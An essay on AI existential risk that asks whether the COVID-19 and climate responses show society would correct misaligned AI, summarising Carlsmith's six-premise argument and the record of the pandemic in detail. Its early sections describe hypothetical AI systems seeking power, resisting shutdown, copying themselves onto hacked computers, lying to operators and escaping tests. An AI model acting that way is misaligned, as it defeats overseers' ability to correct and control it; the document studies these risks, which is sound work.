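# Pandemic and climate responses as evidence about whether society would correct AI failures

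## How pandemics and climate change entered the argument about AI

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently take power away from people. Others agree that AI systems may misbehave in serious ways, but expect people to notice and fix the problem long before it becomes that severe. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about how governments, companies and the public respond once a danger becomes visible. Writers on AI risk have looked for historical evidence on the second question, mainly in the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change.

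Much of the discussion goes back to Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divided the argument for that risk into six premises and put a probability on each. Joseph Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, still treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He objects to its earlier steps, arguing that nobody has shown that AI agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity to get it. If he is right, it matters much less whether people could stop them.

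### The vocabulary of the dispute

A misaligned AI system competently pursues objectives that its makers and users did not intend, which is different from malfunctioning. In a March 2022 talk, recorded in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith likens misalignment to an employee cleverly stealing the company's money, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

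Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom of action because they help with almost any objective. One example is acquiring money. Another is staying switched on, since a system can't pursue any objective once its operators turn it off.

Correction means noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. This can be easy or close to hopeless. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In another, a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers around the world and would be very hard to remove.

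A warning shot is an early, containable failure that shows a larger danger is real, such as a fairly weak system lying to its operators or trying to break out of a test environment while they watch. How much use people could make of one depends on the speed of take-off, the usual name for the transition from moderately advanced AI to far more capable and risky AI. In a gradual take-off, progress is slow enough that weaker systems transform the world for years before the most dangerous ones exist. Carlsmith points out that a take-off can stay exactly on the historical trend and still be fast in calendar time. Early failures would then come too late to teach anyone much.

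### The hopeful claim

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the hopeful view in a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes. He reasoned that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should see signs of the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They then "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and they have time to work on solutions.

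Ordinary commerce gives this some support. Carlsmith himself imagines a cleaning robot that kills the cat in every home where it is used. The maker would probably discover the fault before selling the robot, and otherwise would recall it very quickly, so nobody would expect it to spread until there were no cats left. Aircraft were dangerous at first and are now very safe, after a longer version of the same process.

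Garfinkel's reasoning nevertheless depends on two separate claims. The first, about AI, is that gradual progress produces visible failures, though Garfinkel granted in 2020 that there were no examples yet. The second, about people, is that visible failures make them stop, which Garfinkel qualifies with "presumably or hopefully". Pandemics and climate change bear on the second claim but provide very little evidence about how AI systems behave.

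Some writers reject the hopeful view's premise that AI will give warning shots. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a superintelligent system would give none, and that any disaster people survived to learn from would almost certainly come from a much less capable system. Carlsmith is less pessimistic and expects a good number of warning shots, though he thinks they may grow rarer as systems get better at predicting what humans will detect. Asked in 2022 how he pictured the future, he guessed that people would be well aware of the problem and carry on regardless, which he called "a reasonably mainline scenario". He and Garfinkel could therefore agree about nearly everything that happens in the laboratory and still disagree about how society would respond.

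### The correction premise

Each premise in Carlsmith's argument is conditional on the ones before it. The percentages are his degrees of belief, as of April 2021, about the period up to 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans: 65%.
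2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, with a large impact, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Part of this power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity": 40%.
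6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. The fifth is for the correction premise, that correction fails and the failure is permanent.

The 40% is Carlsmith's probability that society would fail to deal with misaligned AI if his first four premises had already come true, rather than his overall forecast from 2021. In that world, AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, which he puts at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gives the remaining 60% to society regaining control, since there is a very large gap between damage on that scale and the disempowerment of everyone, especially if take-off is slow. But he also thinks that a world that has let things get that far is in a dire position, and that it is "far from certain" that it would regain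 control.

The fourth premise already settles part of the question about society's response. Carlsmith expects warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so the premise can only be true if people responded to them inadequately. He gives this as one of the main reasons for leaving a 35% chance that it is false. Evidence about how societies treat warnings therefore bears on two of his six probabilities, and someone who became much more hopeful after studying the history of pandemics should lower both.

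With the other five numbers fixed, halving the fifth lowers the total to about 2.6%, while certainty that correction fails would raise it only to about 13%. Rohin Shah, who put his own numbers into the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, got 3%, then something nearer 4% after reconsidering the fourth premise. He attributed the difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and said it was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. That seems right, since Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for his premises.

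Carlsmith later raised his own estimate from 5%. In the March 2022 talk he put it somewhere above 10%, and in May he added a note to the report with the same figure. He had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, but he published no new numbers for the individual premises. A change in the fifth premise alone could not easily explain the increase, since its credence would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. The 40% is best read as a 2021 figure that Carlsmith later thought too low, by an amount he did not state.

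*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an Oxford University Press collection, includes a version of Carlsmith's report less than half as long as the original. Thorstad takes his list of premises from that chapter, where the fifth is "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", wording already used in the 2021 abstract. The shorter premise omits "permanently" and "in aggregate", but the idea is the same. In the chapter's conclusion, which Carlsmith quoted when he announced the chapter, he still fears that the human species will be "permanently and involuntarily disempowered", still puts the risk above 10%, and finds it plausible that human efforts to contain and correct the problem will fail. Nothing in the chapter or the announcement indicates that his view of society's ability to respond had changed.

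Other versions of the argument cover the human response in less detail. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reduces the case to five claims, one of which covers both the success of the power-seeking and the catastrophe that follows. Carlsmith's longer version is more useful here because it makes the human response a separate premise with its own probability estimate.

### Where the two cases come in

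Climate change has been part of the argument since Carlsmith's 2021 report, which uses it to explain why relying on warning shots seems overoptimistic to him. He argues that even when everyone knows the existing methods are inadequate, some developers will continue, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because they will accept more of it for profit, power or a lead over competitors. Climate change is his example of a danger that the world has long known about and has not solved. He blames the number of parties involved and their incentives, including externalities, which are costs that a decision imposes on people other than the one making it.

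He briefly uses climate change twice more. He notes that market forces, regulation and legal liability keep safety standards up in industries such as pharmaceuticals, and in a footnote he cites climate change as evidence that they do not always succeed. He cites it again as a reason for pessimism about international coordination when he explains his credence in the fourth premise. In all three places, the problem is how people respond once they know about the harm. He also concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI might be more immediate and direct than harm from greenhouse gases, and easier to trace to whoever caused it. He credits Garfinkel and Holden Karnofsky with suggesting such differences.

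COVID-19 plays no comparable part in the 2021 report, though Carlsmith wrote it during the pandemic. As a yardstick, he cites an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that the virus cost the United States some $16 trillion. He also mentions COVID-19 in a thought experiment in which scientists have bred chimpanzees smarter than any human. The chimpanzees will design vaccines for rewards but would seize power if they saw a good opening. Carlsmith suggests that if a pandemic like COVID-19 broke out, there would be strong pressure to put them to work anyway. He uses the pandemic here as the reason people take the risk and does not consider how well they handled the pandemic itself.

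Carlsmith raised that question in his March 2022 talk. When he reached the fifth premise, he said that humanity might get its act together here, and that his listeners' optimism or pessimism could depend on how competent they thought the response to COVID-19 had been. He did not say at that point how competent he thought it was. A listener would have reason to go below 40% if impressed by the response, or above it if appalled. A few sentences later, Carlsmith cited climate change as proof that knowing about a problem is not enough to fix it. A questioner then suggested that COVID-19 had galvanised people and might serve as a warning shot for worse pandemics, but Carlsmith replied that he doubted it.

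These comparisons don't yet amount to much of an argument. The climate comparison at least offers a mechanism that might carry over to AI, in which many parties gain from continuing while others are harmed. The COVID-19 comparison is a single sentence that doesn't explain which parts of the response matter or how much they should change anyone's view. If Carlsmith has described the climate case correctly, it shows that warnings are not always enough, but not that they usually fail. In the same report, Carlsmith lists technologies that people have held back from, including nuclear power and human cloning.

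### Notice, act in time, remove the cause

"Getting our act together" can mean several things, and a society may manage one without the others. In an actual case, it helps to ask separately whether institutions notice the danger, whether they act in time, and whether their action removes the cause.

Noticing a danger requires the people with the authority to respond to accept that it is real, so a scientist's correct paper is not enough. Acting in time means responding while the worst can still be prevented, and how long that leaves depends on the threat. Some responses are faster than others. Carlsmith notes, at Garfinkel's suggestion, that a company can quickly decide to recall a product, but research that nobody has yet begun takes longer.

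A successful emergency response can hide whether the causes of a failure have been addressed. If developers catch an AI system lying and retrain it with a penalty for lies, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Carlsmith describes this as a band-aid on the system's behaviour that leaves its objectives unchanged. He thinks an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the conditions behind the failures: how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, how strong the incentives are to use AI systems regardless, or how many people are in a position to take the risk.

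The correction premise also sets an unusual standard for success. It is false as long as people keep or recover control, however late they act and however much they lose, provided the problem does not come back and defeat them later. People normally judge the handling of a disaster by the deaths and losses that better decisions would have avoided, and by that measure any world that reaches the fifth premise has already failed. A slow and wasteful pandemic response could therefore be a disgrace by ordinary standards and still count as the kind of correction included in Carlsmith's 60%.

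## The first months of COVID-19: warnings without preparation

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, posted a notice about cases of viral pneumonia. The China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) saw the notice, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), and the WHO's monitoring service found a news report of the same cluster on ProMED, an international outbreak alert system. Less than twelve weeks later, Britain was in lockdown and American states had begun closing down. Public inquiries have since established in some detail what officials knew during those weeks, so the period is a fairly good test of whether institutions notice a danger and act in time.

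### What governments knew and when they acted

For most of January, outsiders could not tell whether the virus spread between people. Chinese scientists published its genome on 11 January, which allowed laboratories anywhere to design a test, but on 14 January the WHO still reported no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. Chinese officials confirmed such transmission on 20 January, and the WHO did so a day later. On 23 January China sealed off Wuhan, a city larger than London. From then on, anyone who followed the news knew that the virus was passing from person to person and that the Chinese government thought it dangerous enough to lock down a city.

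Official bodies began to respond in the same weeks. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a first precautionary meeting on 22 January, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the full report on political decisions from the public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett. On 30 January the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the strongest alarm its rules then allowed. An independent panel that reviewed the world's response concluded that the declaration had taken too long, as Global Issues' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* (2021) reported. The panel partly blamed the rules themselves, which it thought held back rapid action, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. But the declaration still came 53 days before Britain's lockdown, so its lateness can explain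 only part of Britain's delay.

Most governments did little in February. The panel called it "a lost month" for the world, and Hallett used the same phrase about the United Kingdom in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing the British findings. The country's four governments already knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term holiday, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meeting of the Cobra emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

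On 31 January, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, but it was slow to establish testing. The kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent to state laboratories in early February gave unreliable results. Until 29 February, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required other qualified laboratories to wait for its review before using their own tests. For most of February, American officials had little way to tell whether the virus was spreading inside the country.

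Doctors in Lombardy, a rich region in northern Italy, identified a local cluster on 21 February, and within two days the Italian government had sealed off eleven towns. It announced a national lockdown on 9 March. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, date England's first COVID-19 death to 5 March and its first control measure to a week later, when the government told people with a fever or a persistent dry cough to isolate. On 16 March the government advised everyone to reduce social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and on 19 March California became the first American state to issue a stay-at-home order.

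Part of the problem in Britain was a lack of data. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says decision-makers did not see how far the virus had spread because testing was limited and surveillance was poor. It became clear only by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported from the findings that containment had failed by 12 March, but scientists did not advise a change of policy because they did not know how widely the virus was circulating. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic.

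That defence works better for March than for February, because a government that lacks a count of infections can still build the capacity to count them, and the published genome had made this possible since mid-January. The danger was also already known. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* includes a timeline of key exercises that officials held between 2003 and 2018, but Hallett concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Britain made poor use of both the years of general warning and the weeks of specific warning.

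### Taiwan and South Korea

Other governments had the same information and did more in response. Taiwanese health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers on 31 December, the day of the first notice. By the end of January, Taiwan had opened a central command centre, banned the export of surgical masks and linked its health insurance records to travel records so that doctors could see who had been exposed. South Korea confirmed its first case within about a day of the United States. It approved its first commercial test on 4 February, and when a large outbreak began in Daegu two weeks later, it could test thousands of people a day. Neither government ordered a national lockdown in 2020.

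The table gives reported deaths up to 2 December 2020, just before vaccination began in Britain. The figures for England come from Knock and colleagues, and the others are rounded official counts.

| Place | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| England | more than 66,000 | 117 |
| United States | about 270,000 | about 82 |
| South Korea | about 530 | about 1 |
| Taiwan | 7 | about 0.03 |

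Countries count COVID-19 deaths differently, but that does not explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. The gap had narrowed by mid-2023, when official counts had reached roughly 70 to 80 deaths per 100,000 in Taiwan and South Korea and more than 300 in Britain and the United States. Most of the Taiwanese and South Korean deaths came in 2022, when vaccines were widely available, so the two countries' early start had delayed the worst of the epidemic by about two years.

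It is harder to say how much of this early success came from good decisions. Recent experience explains it better than geography does. Taiwan had a serious outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003, and South Korea had one of MERS, another relative, in 2015. Both rewrote their laws and plans afterwards. Britain and the United States had no comparable outbreak of either disease and prepared mainly for influenza. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Britain is mostly an island too, and that helped it little. If recent experience is why Taiwan and South Korea did well, then warning shots can work, at least in the countries they affect directly.

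### The cost of a week

A few weeks mattered so much because the epidemic grew exponentially. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of three days, an outbreak of 1,000 infections grows to about 5,000 if a committee waits one week for better data, and to about 25,000 if it waits two.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on the doubling time. If infections double every five days instead of every three, they grow only 2.6-fold in a week and 7-fold in two weeks. In March 2020 British advisers shortened their estimate of the doubling time from about five days to about three, though critics still dispute exactly when. At the shorter doubling time, a two-week delay leads to more than three times as many infections as at the longer one.

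Exponential growth also makes deaths a very late signal for a government that waits for them before treating a threat as real. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 1% of infected people in England died at the start of the first wave, so one death implied around 100 infections when that person caught the virus. Death typically came about three weeks after infection. If infections doubled every three days, they would have doubled seven times in those three weeks, growing by a factor of 128. On those rough numbers, England had about 13,000 infections on the day of its first death.

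For the same reason, calendar dates are a poor measure of who acted early. New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March, two days after Britain, but it had found only about 200 cases and had no deaths, while Britain had reported more than 300 deaths. New Zealand acted much earlier in its epidemic, and it ended the year with 25 deaths.

The best-known estimate of the harm from Britain's delay comes from Knock and colleagues. They built a model of transmission in England's seven health service regions and fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in blood. They estimate that the reproduction number (R), the average number of people each infected person infects, was about 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. The researchers then reran the model with different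 lockdown dates.

In the model, locking down a week earlier cuts deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, and locking down a week later raises them to 132,800. A week therefore changes the death toll by a factor of about two to three. The simple calculation gave a factor of five, but it counts infections while nothing restrains them, whereas the model covers deaths over a whole wave, including many in care homes, where infections kept rising after lockdown began. Starting the lockdown a week earlier also prevents more deaths in the model than extending it by two weeks, about 23,000 in the first wave compared with about 8,300 by December.

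Hallett's inquiry featured the figure of 23,000 prominently in its findings, published in November 2025. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's statistics regulator, objected in a public letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026). He wrote that the wording overstated the certainty of a model that rests on unavoidable assumptions. He also wrote that the summary attributed the whole reduction to the lockdown, although Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, had confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

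The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, largely accepted the first point. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he agreed that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report describes what an earlier lockdown "could have" done. He conceded less on the second point, answering that the paper had not made its assumption clear and that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all of the evidence, not on one model. Humpherson had said from the start that he was not questioning that conclusion.

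Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the inquiry presented speculation as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the figure "simply not credible" and cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. But an average over many countries, which locked down at very different stages, can't show how many lives England would have saved by locking down a week earlier, while its epidemic was still growing fast.

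The 23,000 is a middle estimate from one model. The model's 95% credible interval for deaths after an earlier start runs from 15,900 to 38,400, a reduction of between about a fifth and two thirds. An earlier lockdown might also have only postponed some of those 23,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues warn that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures came forward too. If, as Humpherson's second point implies, the whole sequence had to start a week earlier to save that many people, the harmful delay was in the second week of March, before Britain had advised people to keep apart. Hallett thinks earlier advice might conceivably have made the lockdown unnecessary, but that is more doubtful because Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdown brought R consistently below 1.

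### Krakovna's comparison with gradual take-off

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a lesson for AI from the pandemic response in an online essay in 2020, during the first wave. The lesson concerned a gradual take-off, which she defined using an economic measure from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under his definition, the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That means sustained growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything in history, before annual growth reaches 100%.

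A gradual take-off is supposed to be safer because people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three advantages during the pandemic and that most used none of them.

The world had already dealt with SARS, but most countries did not apply its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Krakovna expects something similar with AI, where remedies that work on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones. Western countries had at least a month of warning in which to buy protective equipment and build up testing, and most did not. She stresses that these were cheap precautions against a familiar kind of danger, which is a bad sign for how people would prepare for one they find harder to picture. In March, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted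 to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical, while those who played down the danger looked prudent.

She concluded that a gradual take-off may not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improve. She called the essay fairly speculative, and when a reader asked how much the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk, she said it had changed only slightly. She had expected little of institutions, and they did only somewhat worse than that.

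Later evidence supports Krakovna on warning signs but complicates her claim about experience. Taiwan and South Korea learned from earlier outbreaks, but Britain failed to learn even from its own first wave. Hallett found that the government again acted too late in autumn 2020, although scientists had predicted a second wave, testing was far better and the virus was no longer new. By 2021 all four British governments had improved, and they delayed lifting restrictions when the Delta variant appeared. Krakovna later wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have met before. To get this kind of practice, institutions need a series of similar failures that are survivable.

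### Shah's replies and Raemon's answer

Rohin Shah, who later put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but he doubted that it was much evidence of how society would handle a gradual AI take-off. First, the pandemic had created many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas he expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems grew more powerful. Second, most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for this virus but would be fast enough if there were years to respond to AI. Third, alignment work aims to prevent harm rather than react to it, in the hope of learning from failures in limited systems and so never deploying a dangerous one. Shah said he would be pessimistic if the plan were to spot failures in powerful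 systems and then mobilise institutions quickly.

Raemon, a forum user, disputed the first reason, arguing that the worst failures had nothing to do with novelty. The FDA obstructed the expansion of testing. Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment, although it was clear that they would have to within a month. Governments waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed that they had to act at once, and the CDC and the WHO made misleading statements. Raemon said that these problems were well understood at the time and that some countries avoided them. Shah conceded the point in a note added to his comment, saying that institutions had failed even at existing, known problems, so novelty did not really explain the failure. He did not think that this affected his other two reasons.

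The arithmetic behind his point about speed is correct. A danger that doubles every three days doubles twenty times in two months, growing by a factor of about a million. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow by about 12% in the same two months. Whether an institution reacts fast enough depends on how quickly the threat grows, and an institution that is too slow for a virus could cope easily with a threat that develops over a decade.

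But how quickly governments act depends on the kind of threat. They took two months to react to a specific new virus that was filling hospitals, first in Wuhan and then in Lombardy. They had well over a decade after SARS to prepare for the general danger of a pandemic, and still did not. Shah partly anticipated this when he allowed that AI might never produce an obvious crisis of the kind that speeds up decisions, and that warning signs might not lead to action aimed at the largest risks. His reassurance holds if AI failures are as obvious as a full intensive care ward, but if the signs are more like the warnings of a future pandemic, extra years may pass without preparation.

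The distinction between prevention and reaction also holds, though it helps Shah's argument less than it first seems to. He pointed out that nobody can stop new diseases from arising, whereas a company can decide not to deploy an AI system. AI developers therefore have a more direct form of prevention than health ministries do. But if safety depends on prevention, the relevant part of the COVID-19 record is the years before 2020, which went worse than the spring of that year. Shah answered that one should judge those years by what looked worthwhile at the time, and he did not claim to know whether cheap precautions had been available. Stocks of masks and a plan for mass testing seem fairly clear examples of such precautions.

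Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that the pandemic was a better model of a sudden take-off than of a gradual one. The virus had been irrelevant to the world until it suddenly appeared, while in a gradual take-off AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. By contrast, it took months of careful data analysis to show that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu. Another participant replied that the world had seen swine flu, bird flu and Ebola in the previous two decades, and that public figures such as Bill Gates had been warning of the danger. Krakovna then suggested that the response during 2020 is most informative about a take-off that lasts months, and the lack of readiness beforehand about one that lasts years. That seems the right way to divide the evidence, and her main worry still applies. She also doubted that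 familiarity with AI would be enough to resolve it, since people with a harmless robot at home might take it as proof that the fears were exaggerated.

But Shah also observed that humanity did greatly reduce the harm from COVID-19, through lockdowns and later vaccines. Anyone who reasons purely from the track record, he said, should therefore expect humanity to limit the damage from AI too, and at least to avoid extinction. He did not find this argument convincing himself, but offered it to people who infer doom from the same record. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post, similarly argues that such comparisons date from the middle of the crisis and leave out how it ended.

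The contrast between countries is the hardest part to apply to AI. In 2020 Taiwan could protect its own people whatever Britain did. Raemon expected several companies to have similar AI technology about two years before the decisive period, some of them as careful as New Zealand or Singapore and others unable to slow down and think. If a misaligned system from any one company could take power everywhere, the careful companies could not protect themselves as Taiwan did, and the outcome would depend on the least careful developer. If the careful companies could contain the damage or impose their standards on the rest, the early successes of 2020 would be much more encouraging evidence about AI.

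## Lockdowns and vaccines: the strong reaction once the danger was visible

In March 2020, governments that had done little in February took measures that few people had thought possible. By early April, roughly half of the world's population was under orders or advice to stay at home. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June, Sammy Martin (2020) drew a more hopeful lesson from this than Krakovna had drawn from the preceding weeks. Martin agreed that preparation had been poor and the first response slow, but many people who had expected those failures, himself included, had also expected far worse outcomes than those that followed.

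### Predictions that were too gloomy

On 1 March the computer scientist Wei Dai predicted 190 to 760 million deaths, with half the world infected. By June, Good Judgment, a company that pools forecasts, put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at only 1%. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments that copied a few surface features of China's policy not to have high hopes. Within two months New Zealand, Germany and other countries had suppressed their first waves by copying only parts of it. By Martin's account, behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than expected.

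Some of these mistakes are better evidence than others. Dai's numbers imply that 5% to 20% of infected people would die, which seemed possible when early data suggested that 10% to 20% would need a hospital bed. Later estimates of that share were much lower, and Martin calculated 2.3% for Britain that summer. If half the world had caught the virus and 1% of them had died, the death toll would have been about 39 million, so most of Dai's error was about the disease rather than human behaviour. Martin saw this problem and replied that it does not affect predictions about which measures governments would impose or whether people would comply. Those are the predictions that support him, but he chose his examples after seeing which predictions had failed.

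He attributes this to a consistent short-term aversion to danger in governments and individuals, which is stronger than many people suspected and weakens once the threat is no longer imminent. He named it the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a mock-Latin joke in a Terry Pratchett novel meaning "We who are about to die don't want to". It doesn't require planning or foresight. People cut back sharply on going out before their governments imposed lockdowns, and also did so in places that never had one. Sweden, which relied mostly on voluntary caution, had a slower epidemic than the worst forecasts implied.

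Martin finds the same idea in an argument that the philosopher William MacAskill made before the pandemic. MacAskill reasoned that even if Americans cared only about their own survival, they should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so something would have to go wildly wrong for them to ignore it. But people who calculated this way would also have bought masks and testing equipment before 2020, so the record better fits a reflex that starts only when the danger is close.

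### How reaction holds an epidemic steady

In the spring of 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that R in the United States had stayed oddly close to 1 for a month or two. He wondered whether people were relaxing whenever cases fell and staying indoors whenever they rose. Martin took up the suggestion and argued that the effect was regular enough to work like a thermostat.

A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, and that people become more careful as deaths rise:

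R = 3 / (1 + kD)

Here D is the number of deaths per day and k is how strongly people respond to them. With no deaths, R is 3 and the epidemic grows quickly. It stops growing when R is 1, which requires 1 + kD = 3, so D = 2/k. If k is 0.002, that means 1,000 deaths a day. At 500 deaths a day R is 1.5 and deaths rise, while at 2,000 it is 0.6 and they fall. Deaths therefore move back towards 1,000 a day, even though nobody set that level as a target.

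This kind of reaction stops explosive growth, but if deaths level off at 1,000 a day, that is still 365,000 a year. Harm settles at the level people will tolerate before they change their behaviour, and a population that responded twice as strongly would still lose 500 people a day. Better medicine might not reduce deaths much either. If doctors halved the share of infected people who die, a public that watched only the death count would relax until twice as many people were catching the virus and deaths were back at 1,000 a day.

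A government that acts without waiting for deaths can do much better. If testing and isolation cut transmission by half regardless of the death count, the 3 in the formula becomes 1.5 and deaths settle at 250 a day. If they cut it by more than two thirds, R stays below 1 even when nobody is dying, and the epidemic dies out. Taiwan came close to this in 2020. Martin made a similar point, that where the reflex already holds R near 1, a few extra measures by a government with some foresight can be decisive.

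In the model so far, people see the harm at once. In reality, deaths follow infections by about three weeks. If each round of infection takes five days, about four rounds happen in that time. When the public first sees 500 deaths a day, R has been at least 1.5 throughout those weeks, so infections have already grown about fivefold and daily deaths will reach roughly 2,500. People then remain frightened for weeks after infections have started to fall. Later they relax because death counts are low, while the next wave is already growing.

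In this model, such waves die away if people respond to information less than about 12 days old (π/2 × 5 × 3/2, from the standard stability condition for a fixed delay). If the information is older, the waves keep returning until immunity, which the model leaves out, damps them. Test results and hospital admissions arrive earlier than deaths, so good surveillance makes the reaction steadier as well as faster.

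More detailed epidemic models give similar results. In *Resilience management during large-scale epidemic outbreaks* (2017), a false sense of security draws people back to normal life and often causes further peaks, as some researchers believe happened in 1918. *Saddle-node bifurcation of limit cycles in an epidemic model* (2022) examines how repeated waves can arise when people become less cautious after long precautions and low infection rates. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) compares epidemics with and without risk awareness. Awareness lowers the share of people infected in the long run from 5.8% to 1.6%, but it makes the waves last longer, and the disease never disappears.

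The American epidemic did oscillate for a while. Martin reported in a later comment that the estimated R for the United States had completed one full cycle around 1. But average daily deaths rose from about 1,000 at the summer peak to more than 3,000 in January 2021, after cold weather had driven people indoors and many had tired of precautions. This kind of correction offers only limited protection, because the level of harm people tolerate can triple in six months.

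### What lockdowns added

Lockdowns pushed R well below the level at which voluntary caution tended to hold it. Martin cites values of 0.6 to 0.8 for Europe and 0.4 for Wuhan, and Knock and colleagues' estimate of 0.68 for England falls within the European range. Infections stay level at an R of 1, but at 0.7 they fall by three quarters in four rounds of infection, or about three weeks.

It is harder to say how many lives the orders themselves saved. Martin quotes an Imperial College estimate that Europe's lockdowns had saved about 3 million lives by the time he wrote. The estimate's baseline is an epidemic nobody tried to slow, but Martin himself argues that frightened people would have stayed at home without orders. The 3 million therefore includes lives saved by voluntary caution as well as by compulsion. Critics of Hallett's inquiry cite a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced deaths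 by only about 3%, but it compared them with milder policies that relied on recommendations. Much of the difference between the two results comes from their assumptions about what people would have done without an order.

A strong public reaction can also slow an epidemic without preventing most infections. In the model in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023), a stronger behavioural response lowers the peak, which protects hospitals. But if people respond to the overall level of infection rather than to outbreaks among their own contacts, the total number who eventually catch the disease falls only a little. Most people are still infected in that case, so the delay saves many lives only if something better, such as a vaccine, arrives in the meantime.

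### A vaccine within a year

Vaccines, a better remedy than lockdowns, arrived very quickly. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, before Chinese officials had confirmed that the virus spread between people. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the day the British government advised everyone to reduce social contact. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. This was the first authorisation based on a completed large trial; Russia had approved its own vaccine in August without one. Britain began vaccinating people outside trials on 8 December, and the United States authorised the same vaccine three days later.

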